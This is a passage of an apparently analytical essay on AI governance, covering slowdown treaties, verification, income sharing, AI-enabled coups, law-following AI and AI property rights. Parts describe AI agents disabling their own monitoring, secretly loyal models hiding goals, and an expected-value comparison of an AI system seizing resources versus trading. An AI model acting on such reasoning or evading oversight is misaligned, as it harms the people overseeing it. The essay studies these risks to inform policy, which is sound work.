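A waiting period is more likely to narrow the gap between the leading company and its rivals than to widen it, because the leader must wait each time it advances the frontier, while a company further behind can use its newest model at once. Thresholds that require expensive proof of safety would help rich companies, though less so if they applied only near the frontier. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its voluntary steps. This is weak evidence that investors did not expect the steps to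 cost the company much, because other news also affects the share price.

### The antitrust suit and the case for an exemption

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then pay more or get worse products.

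The subscribers would have to show that the companies had an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit against telephone companies because similar behaviour alone did not suggest a conspiracy. Executives who praise the same essay within hours of each other may simply share an opinion. Antitrust law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt competition. The companies would be at greater legal risk if their leaders had privately promised each other to delay particular models.

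Safety would be a poor defence for a private agreement of that kind. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' rule against bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition led to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition and that the engineers could not substitute their own judgment.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both positions are plausible because they apply to different kinds of cooperation. Companies can usually share a method for detecting deception without much legal risk. Agreeing to delay training is much riskier, and a company that loses an antitrust case must pay three times the damage. An exemption would let companies slow down together without each fearing the others would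 race ahead.

The case against an exemption is that companies could use it to protect their profits. Executives who may lawfully discuss when to release models can easily go on to discuss prices, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether companies had delayed a release for safety or to sell their old models for longer. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) questioned for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies predict what the government would do, but private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers could still sue.

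Congress could instead allow only agreements that officials supervise. In 2020, for example, the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, with protection from antitrust claims. If the law required a waiting period, companies would not need this protection for the delay itself, because obeying the same law is not an agreement between them.

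## Agreements between countries

A waiting period in American law would not bind a company in Beijing. This is why President Trump refuses to slow down. He told reporters that the US was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Whether he is right depends mostly on whether the value of a lead outweighs the danger of the race.

### When slowing down alone is self-defeating

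Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or slow down. A country that races alone gains a lead worth 3, and its rival loses 3. If either country races, both are in danger, because an AI system that escapes control in one would threaten the other. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country if the average loss from that danger is 2 for each country, and if it is 5.

| Its own choice | Its rival's choice | Danger costs 2 | Danger costs 5 |
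|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Slow down | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Slow down | 1 | −2 |
| Slow down | Race | −5 | −8 |
| Race | Race | −2 | −5 |

If the danger counts as a loss of 2, the countries are in the same position as the two competing companies in the earlier example. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with −2, although both would prefer 0.

If the danger lowers a country's payoff by 5, the country does better by slowing down when its rival slows down (0 instead of −2) and by racing when its rival races (−5 instead of −8). Each would slow down if it were more than 60% confident that the other would do the same.

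Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping its word, helps in both cases. When the danger is set at 5, neither country wants to cheat on a rival that is slowing down, so inspections only need to raise each side's confidence in the other above 60%. When the danger is set at 2, cheating is tempting and inspections have to deter it. Suppose detection comes early enough for the rival to resume racing before the cheat gains a lead. Cheating then yields 1 if undetected and −2 if detected, so it is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. Late detection deters much less, because the cheat already has the lead.

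In both columns, a country that slows down alone does 3 worse than if it had raced. But the table assumes that its rival would continue at full speed. Lifland and colleagues doubt that China would, because Chinese companies learn from American models. Suppose that when the US slows down alone, the danger falls from 5 to 3 and China's lead is worth only 1. The US then gets −4, which is better than the −5 from a race. Slowing down alone is worthwhile if the remaining danger plus the value of the lead given up is less than the danger when both countries race.

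Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt, estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It is uncertain how much China would then slow down without newer American models to copy, and the case for an American slowdown without China depends heavily on this.

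The table also assumes that a joint slowdown is equally good for both countries, which may not be true. If a freeze made the American lead permanent and this was a loss of 3 for China, China would prefer the race whenever the danger was a loss of only 2, however good the inspectors were. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes this objection to plans that rely on verification. It would be hard to win support in Washington for a deal that lets China catch up, and Beijing would see a deal that preserves the American lead as containment.

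### From shared alerts to a ban

Countries could most easily agree on a system of incident alerts. If an American company found that its agents could disable their own monitoring, it would tell a contact in China, and Chinese companies could check their systems for the same fault. Sharing alerts makes sense even between countries racing to develop general AI, because each is in danger from the other's accidents. The system needs little verification, though a country might hide an incident that revealed a new capability.

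Common tests would let one country rely on another's results. The countries would have to agree on the tests and make sure the model a company submits is the one it uses.

A limit on large training runs is much harder to agree on, because it restricts the race itself. Each side would want to know where the other's chips are and how they are being used. A ban on superintelligence would need all of this, along with controls on research and some way to stop countries that never signed from building it.

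### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Older models would still exist, so the treaty would limit further training of them to 10^23 operations.

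Many existing models exceed the main limit. Scher and colleagues point out that earlier treaties also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

The US and China would run the treaty through a council in which each had a veto. Within 120 days, every country would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a declared site. An H100 performs just under 10^15 operations a second, so even at full efficiency 16 of them would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. Such a small group of chips therefore poses little threat at present.

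But the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, four years from now, 16 chips could do what takes about 1,300 today. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to stop the limits from becoming useless.

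By one estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research the treaty would ban, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But a researcher can work out a better training method with a notebook and a few chips, so the ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, and the treaty's other parts depend on it.

### Plan A

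The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal, called Plan A, that slows AI development without stopping it permanently. In this scenario, the US and China declare their computing power and pause all new training. After long negotiations, training resumes on the condition that companies publish their research methods, but not their models' weights. Each country regulates its own companies, and the other country can see what those companies are doing. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

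Openness is meant to make cheating less rewarding, because a secret project would have to advance faster than public ones that had far more chips and kept improving. Under MIRI's treaty, the declared projects would stop advancing, so a secret project would have years to overtake them.

Plan A's disadvantage is that it would build up a large stock of chips and better models, which could be used in a new race if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project therefore wants China to build its new data centres in Canada and America to build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them. If the deal failed, each side would destroy its own data centres to stop its rival from taking them. Friedman objects that this could make a crisis more dangerous, because a country that feared losing its data centres would have a reason to act first. He also notes that Canada and Mongolia have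 their own interests.

*A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the project's comparison of Plan A with a complete pause. The comparison favours a pause if the agreement would last and more capable AI would do little for safety research, and Plan A if the agreement would probably break down and more capable AI could safely help with that research. This seems the right way to choose, but a fragile agreement also strengthens the objection that Plan A would leave more chips for the next race.

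In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says he and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it did, he thinks it would carry roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Friedman adds that the project's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%.

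### What inspectors could check

| What inspectors would check | How developed the method is | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Sales records exist, but a worldwide register does not | Smuggled chips and chips sold before tracking began |
| Data centres | Physical inspections could start now | Small or disguised sites |
| Power use | Meters exist, but methods for matching power to a particular task need research | What the chips are calculating |
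| Records of training runs | Research stage | Undeclared runs and records designed to fool the check |
| Security features in chips | Two to five years away for strong versions | Older chips, and flaws planted by the manufacturer |
| Staff, through interviews and whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Small, loyal teams |

A few companies make nearly all new chips, which makes them easier to track. MIRI's treaty would require countries to update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which China would probably not allow to sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest using the same arrangement as for Taiwan's nuclear facilities, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the nuclear treaty.

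*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher et al., 2025) says that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. They would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Undeclared sites are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. If each chip and its cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 10,000 chips draws 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory.

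That is not good enough for MIRI's treaty. At 40% efficiency, 10,000 hidden H100s would pass its limit of 10^24 operations in three days and reach 10^26, the threshold in several American laws, in less than ten months. Finding smaller sites would require sales records and police searches. Inspectors would depend on the local government for both, and that government may be the one cheating.

Kokotajlo is less worried, because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Scher and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. If the world had 20 million H100s, the remaining 1% would be 200,000 chips. Each position makes sense for its own plan, because a small hidden share is tolerable if everyone else keeps advancing, but much less so if everyone else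 has stopped.

Inspectors who have located the chips still have to find out what they are being used for. They can tell from a power meter that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model. To let inspectors check a declared training run, a company could hand over its code, its data and versions of the model saved during training. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches on a computer that both sides trust to see whether they got the same result. They would then compare the total declared work with the power used. If the power implied 10^26 operations and the company had declared only 7 × 10^25, it would have to account for the other 30%.

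In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues examine this method and five others, including devices that intercept the data passing between chips. They conclude that states could eventually be confident of catching violations, because a violator would have to defeat several independent checks at once. But states will probably be able to evade the technical checks until researchers solve many problems, such as how to recognise data designed to fool a rerun. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

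Baker and colleagues also warn that inspectors could steal models and code. The equipment therefore has to prove that a company kept to the rules without revealing its secrets, which is much harder than letting an inspector look. Rivals can work on such tools before they agree on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the US and the Soviet Union jointly tried out ways to measure nuclear tests. Today's rivals could try out their tools together in an ordinary data centre, and the think tank IFP has proposed building a fully verifiable one.

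Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring had not started or was behind schedule, although the scenario requires all of it within about three years.

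Even perfect verification would show only that countries were obeying the agreed limit. If that limit was too high, a country could build a dangerous AI system without breaking the agreement.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). These proposals do not include a limit on development, and most are among the easier kinds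 of agreement.

Even so, a year is very little time. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which all 193 member states can attend, first met in July. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that it currently has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. In consultations before the July meeting, governments gave priority to building up their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first.

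Two weeks before Guterres spoke, a much smaller group signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. CeSIA has a point, because the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, but an alert system among these companies would still be useful.

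The absence of the US and China matters more than the small number of signatories. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN panel's finding that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement without them would therefore cover very little of frontier AI.

China's position is less clear than America's. TechRadar reports that when American executives called for a slowdown in September, Beijing dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, so China had reason to see his proposal as a plan to keep it behind. Its reaction is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer of equal limits.

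In November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

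If China's leaders share that fear, they may count the danger as a loss of 5 rather than 2, which would make a deal much easier. But one essay does not commit the government to anything, and Friedman argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risk and still refuse inspections that would weaken the Party's control. China is also building an institution called the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July.

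### One treaty that held and one that a signatory evaded

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, including the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member eventually joined, and the world now uses about 99% less of these chemicals. Manufacturers had substitutes to sell, richer countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Some companies cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell.

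The Biological Weapons Convention, signed from 1972, bans the development and possession of germ weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the US objected that they would expose company and defence secrets without catching cheats.

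The comparison suggests that an AI treaty needs verification and some benefit for those who comply. But the Montreal Protocol was easier to verify, because any country can measure CFCs in the air, while a secret training run leaves no trace there. CFCs were also easier to give up, because refrigerators work about as well with other gases, while no substitute for superintelligence offers the same power. Several years of illegal CFC production only delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but the effects of a single secret superintelligence might be irreversible.

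AI is in one respect better suited to a treaty than weapons are. Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that owns them, while an AI system might act against its makers. A government that believed this would have a reason to limit its own AI development even if it did not care about its rival.

Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so they are also easier to find than germ-weapons laboratories, which can fit inside an ordinary vaccine plant. If the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, AI projects will become harder to find, and a treaty that inspectors could enforce today may be unenforceable in ten years.

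## Laws for society after the transition

Even if treaties and domestic laws kept AI under human control, people would still have to decide who receives the income from it, who gives it orders and whether AI systems can own anything. Legislators could settle these questions now or leave them until later, when people will know much more.

### Whether some questions need answers in advance

There is a simple argument for leaving these laws until after the transition. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other law will matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it how to share wealth or govern outer space, and get better answers than anyone could give today. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect a century of technological progress within a few years, accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand today adds little if AI will soon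 search much faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that waiting for more capable AI fails for problems that arrive before the AI that could solve them. A president or chief executive might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and the more capable AI that came later would then obey that person. Waiting also fails for later problems if the chance to deal with them comes early. The norms governments are now forming on autonomous weapons could affect how many drones armies build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years. Because terms of office last for years, the leaders who will handle the transition may win election long before it starts.

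MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the US and China could each promise to share power and resources if it reached superintelligence first, because a guaranteed 20% of everything is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it. They would need to agree before either knows who will win, because a country that had already won would have no reason to share.

Suppose the value of a share grows with its square root, so that a quarter of the world's resources is worth half as much as all of them. A country with an 80% chance of winning should then accept any guaranteed share above 64%, and its rival should accept anything above 4%, so there is plenty of room for a deal. But if each country puts its own chance at 80%, both demand more than 64% and no deal is possible. A deal would also require the winner to keep its promise when it was strong enough to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse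 hope that new technology will make such commitments credible, but it may come too late if it arrives only with superintelligence.

People who want to wait can also appeal to democracy. Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive". Voters form a view and the government responds to it. This is a good argument against a law that fixes an outcome for ever, such as a constitutional formula for dividing the income from AI, but a poor one against laws that protect the ability to decide later. A rule that no one person may command every military robot barely limits future voters, and without it their votes might stop mattering. A temporary ban on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, would likewise give people time to think, with help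 from superintelligence.

Postponing a decision can also settle it unintentionally. James Tillman of the research group Forethought argues in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* that rules written for today's models could end up governing far more capable ones, because training data, company processes, users' habits and public expectations all make the rules hard to change.

### Sharing the income

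Most adults live mainly on wages. Suppose a country has 100 million adults and an output of $10 trillion a year, of which $6 trillion goes to wages and $4 trillion to the owners of companies, machines, land and other capital. AI then doubles output to $20 trillion, but wages fall to $4 trillion and the owners receive $16 trillion. Average wages per adult fall from $60,000 to $40,000. Replacing the lost wages would cost $2 trillion a year, an eighth of what the owners now receive.

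A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020. The promise costs a company almost nothing while such profits look unlikely, so companies might agree to it now even if they would refuse later. But if competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gains will go to the businesses that use it, and the clause may never pay out.

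A tax on capital income would reach those businesses too. Companies could avoid some of it by reporting their profits in low-tax countries, and the tax would discourage some investment. A tax on computing is harder to avoid, because data centres are large and hard to move. However, it would tax AI used to find cancer drugs as heavily as AI used to write advertisements.

A public ownership fund buys shares in companies and pays the returns to citizens. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. According to *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, OpenAI's 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposes a Public Wealth Fund and treats basic access to AI as close to a universal service. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* praises the paper as more comprehensive than anything from policymakers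 so far, but warns that technology companies' proposals tend to serve their own interests.

With invented but plausible rates, the four measures would raise very different amounts in the example:

| Measure | Assumption | Raised each year | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Three AI companies earn $1 trillion each and give up 20% of profits above $500 billion | $300 billion | $3,000 |
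| Tax on capital income | An extra 10% of $16 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $16,000 |
| Tax on computing | 10% of $5 trillion spent on computing | $500 billion | $5,000 |
| Public fund | The fund owns 5% of all capital | $800 billion | $8,000 |

Only the tax on capital income comes close to replacing the lost $20,000. The fund could buy a larger share of capital for the same money if it bought before the change. If capital sells for 20 times its yearly income, a 5% share costs $4 trillion before the change and $16 trillion afterwards. The real saving would be smaller, because investors who expected the change would already have pushed prices up. A fund also makes the government part-owner of the companies it regulates, which gives officials a financial reason to regulate them leniently.

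The main objection to passing such laws now is that AI may not reduce wages, and the evidence of job loss is still mixed. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours. Both results could be right, since a company can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. Both are weak evidence about general AI, which could do many more jobs than the chatbots they covered.

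Congress could deal with this uncertainty by passing a tax that starts only when wages fall below, say, half of national income. If that never happened, nobody would pay. A fund is harder to justify on mixed evidence because the government has to buy shares before it knows what will happen, although it would still own them if the forecast proved wrong.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A ruler who no longer needed anyone's cooperation could repeal all of these laws. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after three days. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, nobody could refuse that person's orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025)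 adds that a government today has to avoid harming the people its soldiers and police come from, because those forces may otherwise let it fall. AI surveillance could also help a government break up protests before they put any pressure on it.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. The head of state might openly demand that military AI put his or her commands first. A company's chief executive might secretly make AI systems loyal to him or her personally and have them build the same loyalty into their successors, until one generation runs military robots. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack the army's robots or design new weapons.

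Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, so secret loyalty is technically possible. But the full scenarios require AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and two of the three also require governments and armies to rely on it. If legislators waited for those conditions, the people who stood to gain would be harder to overrule. At present, even powerful leaders have reason to support limits, because none of them can be sure of ending up in control.

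Davidson and colleagues want governments to bar their AI from serving partisan interests, and to buy military AI from several suppliers so that one compromised company could not control the whole force. They would also forbid any one person to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. That limit would have to be low, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Developers would have to check their models for secret loyalties and share the models' capabilities with several independent groups.

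Somebody has to enforce these rules against the government. Stefan Torges, also of Forethought, notes that governments will use AI in areas where their powers are already least checked, including intelligence and policing. Companies cannot enforce limits on those uses, and legislatures mostly cannot see them. He proposes laws on government AI and oversight of each branch of government by the others. A determined leader could still ignore a statute, so the rules would work better if the AI systems would not carry out illegal orders.

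### AI agents that must obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require AI agents in high-stakes work, especially government work, to be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. An agent asked to destroy evidence or spy on a judge without a warrant would refuse, as an honest official should. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

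Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, which works badly for words like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can already read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, and that future agents could look up changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They see an agent's duty to obey the law as a complement to making people liable for their agents' conduct. Liability is weakest against the government, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that officials should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it government power.

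Deciding what an agent should do is harder when the law is unclear. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI system that is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and receives an order that might be unconstitutional. How sure should it be before it refuses? Suppose that one order in a thousand is illegal and the agent judges 99% of orders correctly. Out of 100,000 orders, it would refuse 99 of the 100 illegal ones, but also 999 legal ones, or about ten legal orders for every illegal one.

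An elected government could hardly work like that. The agent could instead refuse only in clear cases and refer doubtful orders to a court or an independent lawyer. The delay would matter little in a tax office but could be dangerous in a war, when an hour may decide a battle.

Law-following AI also gives no protection against a ruler who controls the legislature, because that ruler can legalise an order before giving it. O'Keefe and colleagues sensibly include core parts of constitutional law among the agent's duties, since constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws. The proposal is still probably the best replacement for the soldier who refuses to fire, provided that developers can show an agent will behave as designed under pressure, which they cannot yet do reliably.

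### Tools, duties or property

A legal duty that binds an AI agent itself would be new. Today the law treats AI systems as tools, so the owner or developer is responsible for what the systems do. This rule is simple and keeps people from blaming their software. It works less well when an agent does something that nobody ordered or foresaw, as in the July 2026 break-ins.

O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents duties without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. Spain can tax an estate that no heir has yet accepted, for example. An agent without property could not pay damages, so its owner would still have to compensate the victim. The main benefit of giving agents duties is that courts could find an agent's act illegal without proof of what any person intended,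 and regulators could order developers to correct the agent or shut it down.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if AI systems with goals of their own could make contracts, own property and sue for damages. If a system has no such rights, people can shut it down or take whatever it earns, so it may have little to lose by turning against them. People who expect this have reason to strike first. With these rights, AI systems and people could trade, and both would lose the benefits of that trade if they fought.

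Suppose such a system could try to seize resources worth 30, with a 10% chance of success and nothing left if it failed. The attempt is worth 3 on average. If the system can never keep anything it earns, 3 is better than nothing. If it could earn and keep 10 through honest contracts, it would do better to trade. But if its chance of success rose to 50%, the attempt would be worth 15, more than the contracts. Property rights therefore protect people best against systems that are not yet powerful enough to win, but they might also help those systems gain that power.

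In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by Forethought, Elliott Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers could remedy this by training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. A system that valued resources by their square root would value a guaranteed 10 units at about 3.2 and even a 50% chance of 30 units at about 2.7, so it would still choose the contracts. The remedy depends on this training working in a system whose other aims have gone wrong.

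Letting AI systems own property also carries an economic risk, because systems that work day and night and spend almost nothing on themselves could come to own most of a country's wealth without breaking a law. Legislators could allow AI systems to hold modest sums but forbid them to own weapons or data centres or to fund politicians. Legislators would also have to prevent people from hiding their own assets in an AI system's name. For now, giving AI systems duties but no right to own property looks safer, because a legislature can add rights later much more easily than it can take them back from wealthy owners.

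### If AI systems have interests of their own

Salib and Goldstein's argument would apply even to a system that felt nothing. The separate argument from AI welfare is that if an AI system can suffer, people should care about its treatment for its own sake, even if it is too weak to threaten anyone. It would need protection from cruel treatment, but not necessarily the right to make contracts or own property. Laws against animal cruelty similarly impose duties on people without giving animals duties or property.

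Nobody knows whether any AI system can suffer, and there is no agreed test. A model's own statements are weak evidence because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing, and its developer also trained it on how to describe itself. If AI systems do have feelings, companies could mistreat millions of copies at once. But if they do not, giving them a right not to be deleted would protect no one and could stop engineers from shutting down a dangerous model. Giving them a right to vote would be even worse, because a company could create a million voters overnight.

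MacAskill and Moorhouse put the rights of digital beings among the questions that need early work, because the first rules could last. An industry that depends on AI labour would also resist new restrictions on how it treats that labour. Early laws could be modest and postpone full legal rights until there is better evidence. They could, for instance, fund research on how to detect suffering and bar companies from training models to deny feelings they might have.

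### The November 2026 dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, AI leaders publicly disagreed about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that if cars prove safer without human drivers, people should mostly stop driving, and that the same reasoning applies once AI is better at preventing disasters.

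Mills also cited past remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

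Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026), he wrote that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea". He has a mixed view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and thinks limits may be needed where automation eliminates too many jobs or where AI builds its successors with too little supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

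Other leaders took these positions:

- Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports. In their November 30 proposal for capability limits, Altman and Brockman gave keeping people in control as a reason to go on building AI as well as to limit it.
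- Dean Ball says that many people in the industry expect AI to push humans aside. In a Harvard lecture he called this a "silent consensus" that rests on a feeling that the outcome is inevitable, not that it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He rejects it, and Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, makes clear that he speaks for himself and not for OpenAI.
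- Elon Musk repeated his view that people will become "like pet Labradors", though he also backs technology that would connect human brains to computers.
- Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, argued from the Book of Genesis that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei accusing unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Amodei has a point, because all these companies sell AI that takes over more and more work, though his rivals could answer that Anthropic does too. Amodei and Altman both say that AI should not govern people.

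Their agreement leaves open where a task ends and governing begins. A tax office might let AI choose whom to audit, then calculate what each person owes, then decide the appeals. Each step is a task, but after the last one officials no longer make any decisions about anyone's taxes. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that people could similarly lose control of finance and politics because they no longer understand them.

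A legislature could reserve certain decisions for people, such as going to war, sending someone to prison or changing the constitution, and guarantee the right to appeal any other decision to a human. It would also have to make sure that the people involved really decide. An official who must approve a thousand AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, which is probably too little time to judge it.

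## The case for special technical research and the objections to it

A law can give an official more than 29 seconds to consider an AI system's recommendation, but the official also needs some way to tell whether the recommendation is sound. Nobody has a reliable one for systems that know more than the people checking them, and no statute can supply it. Special technical research is research that scientists would have little reason to do now if they did not expect general AI. The argument for funding it has four premises:

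1. People must solve some technical problems before or during the transition.
2. Markets will underfund this work, because everyone shares the benefits.
3. Some of the work takes time that later money cannot buy back.
4. Researchers can do useful work now.

### Problems that rule out trial and error

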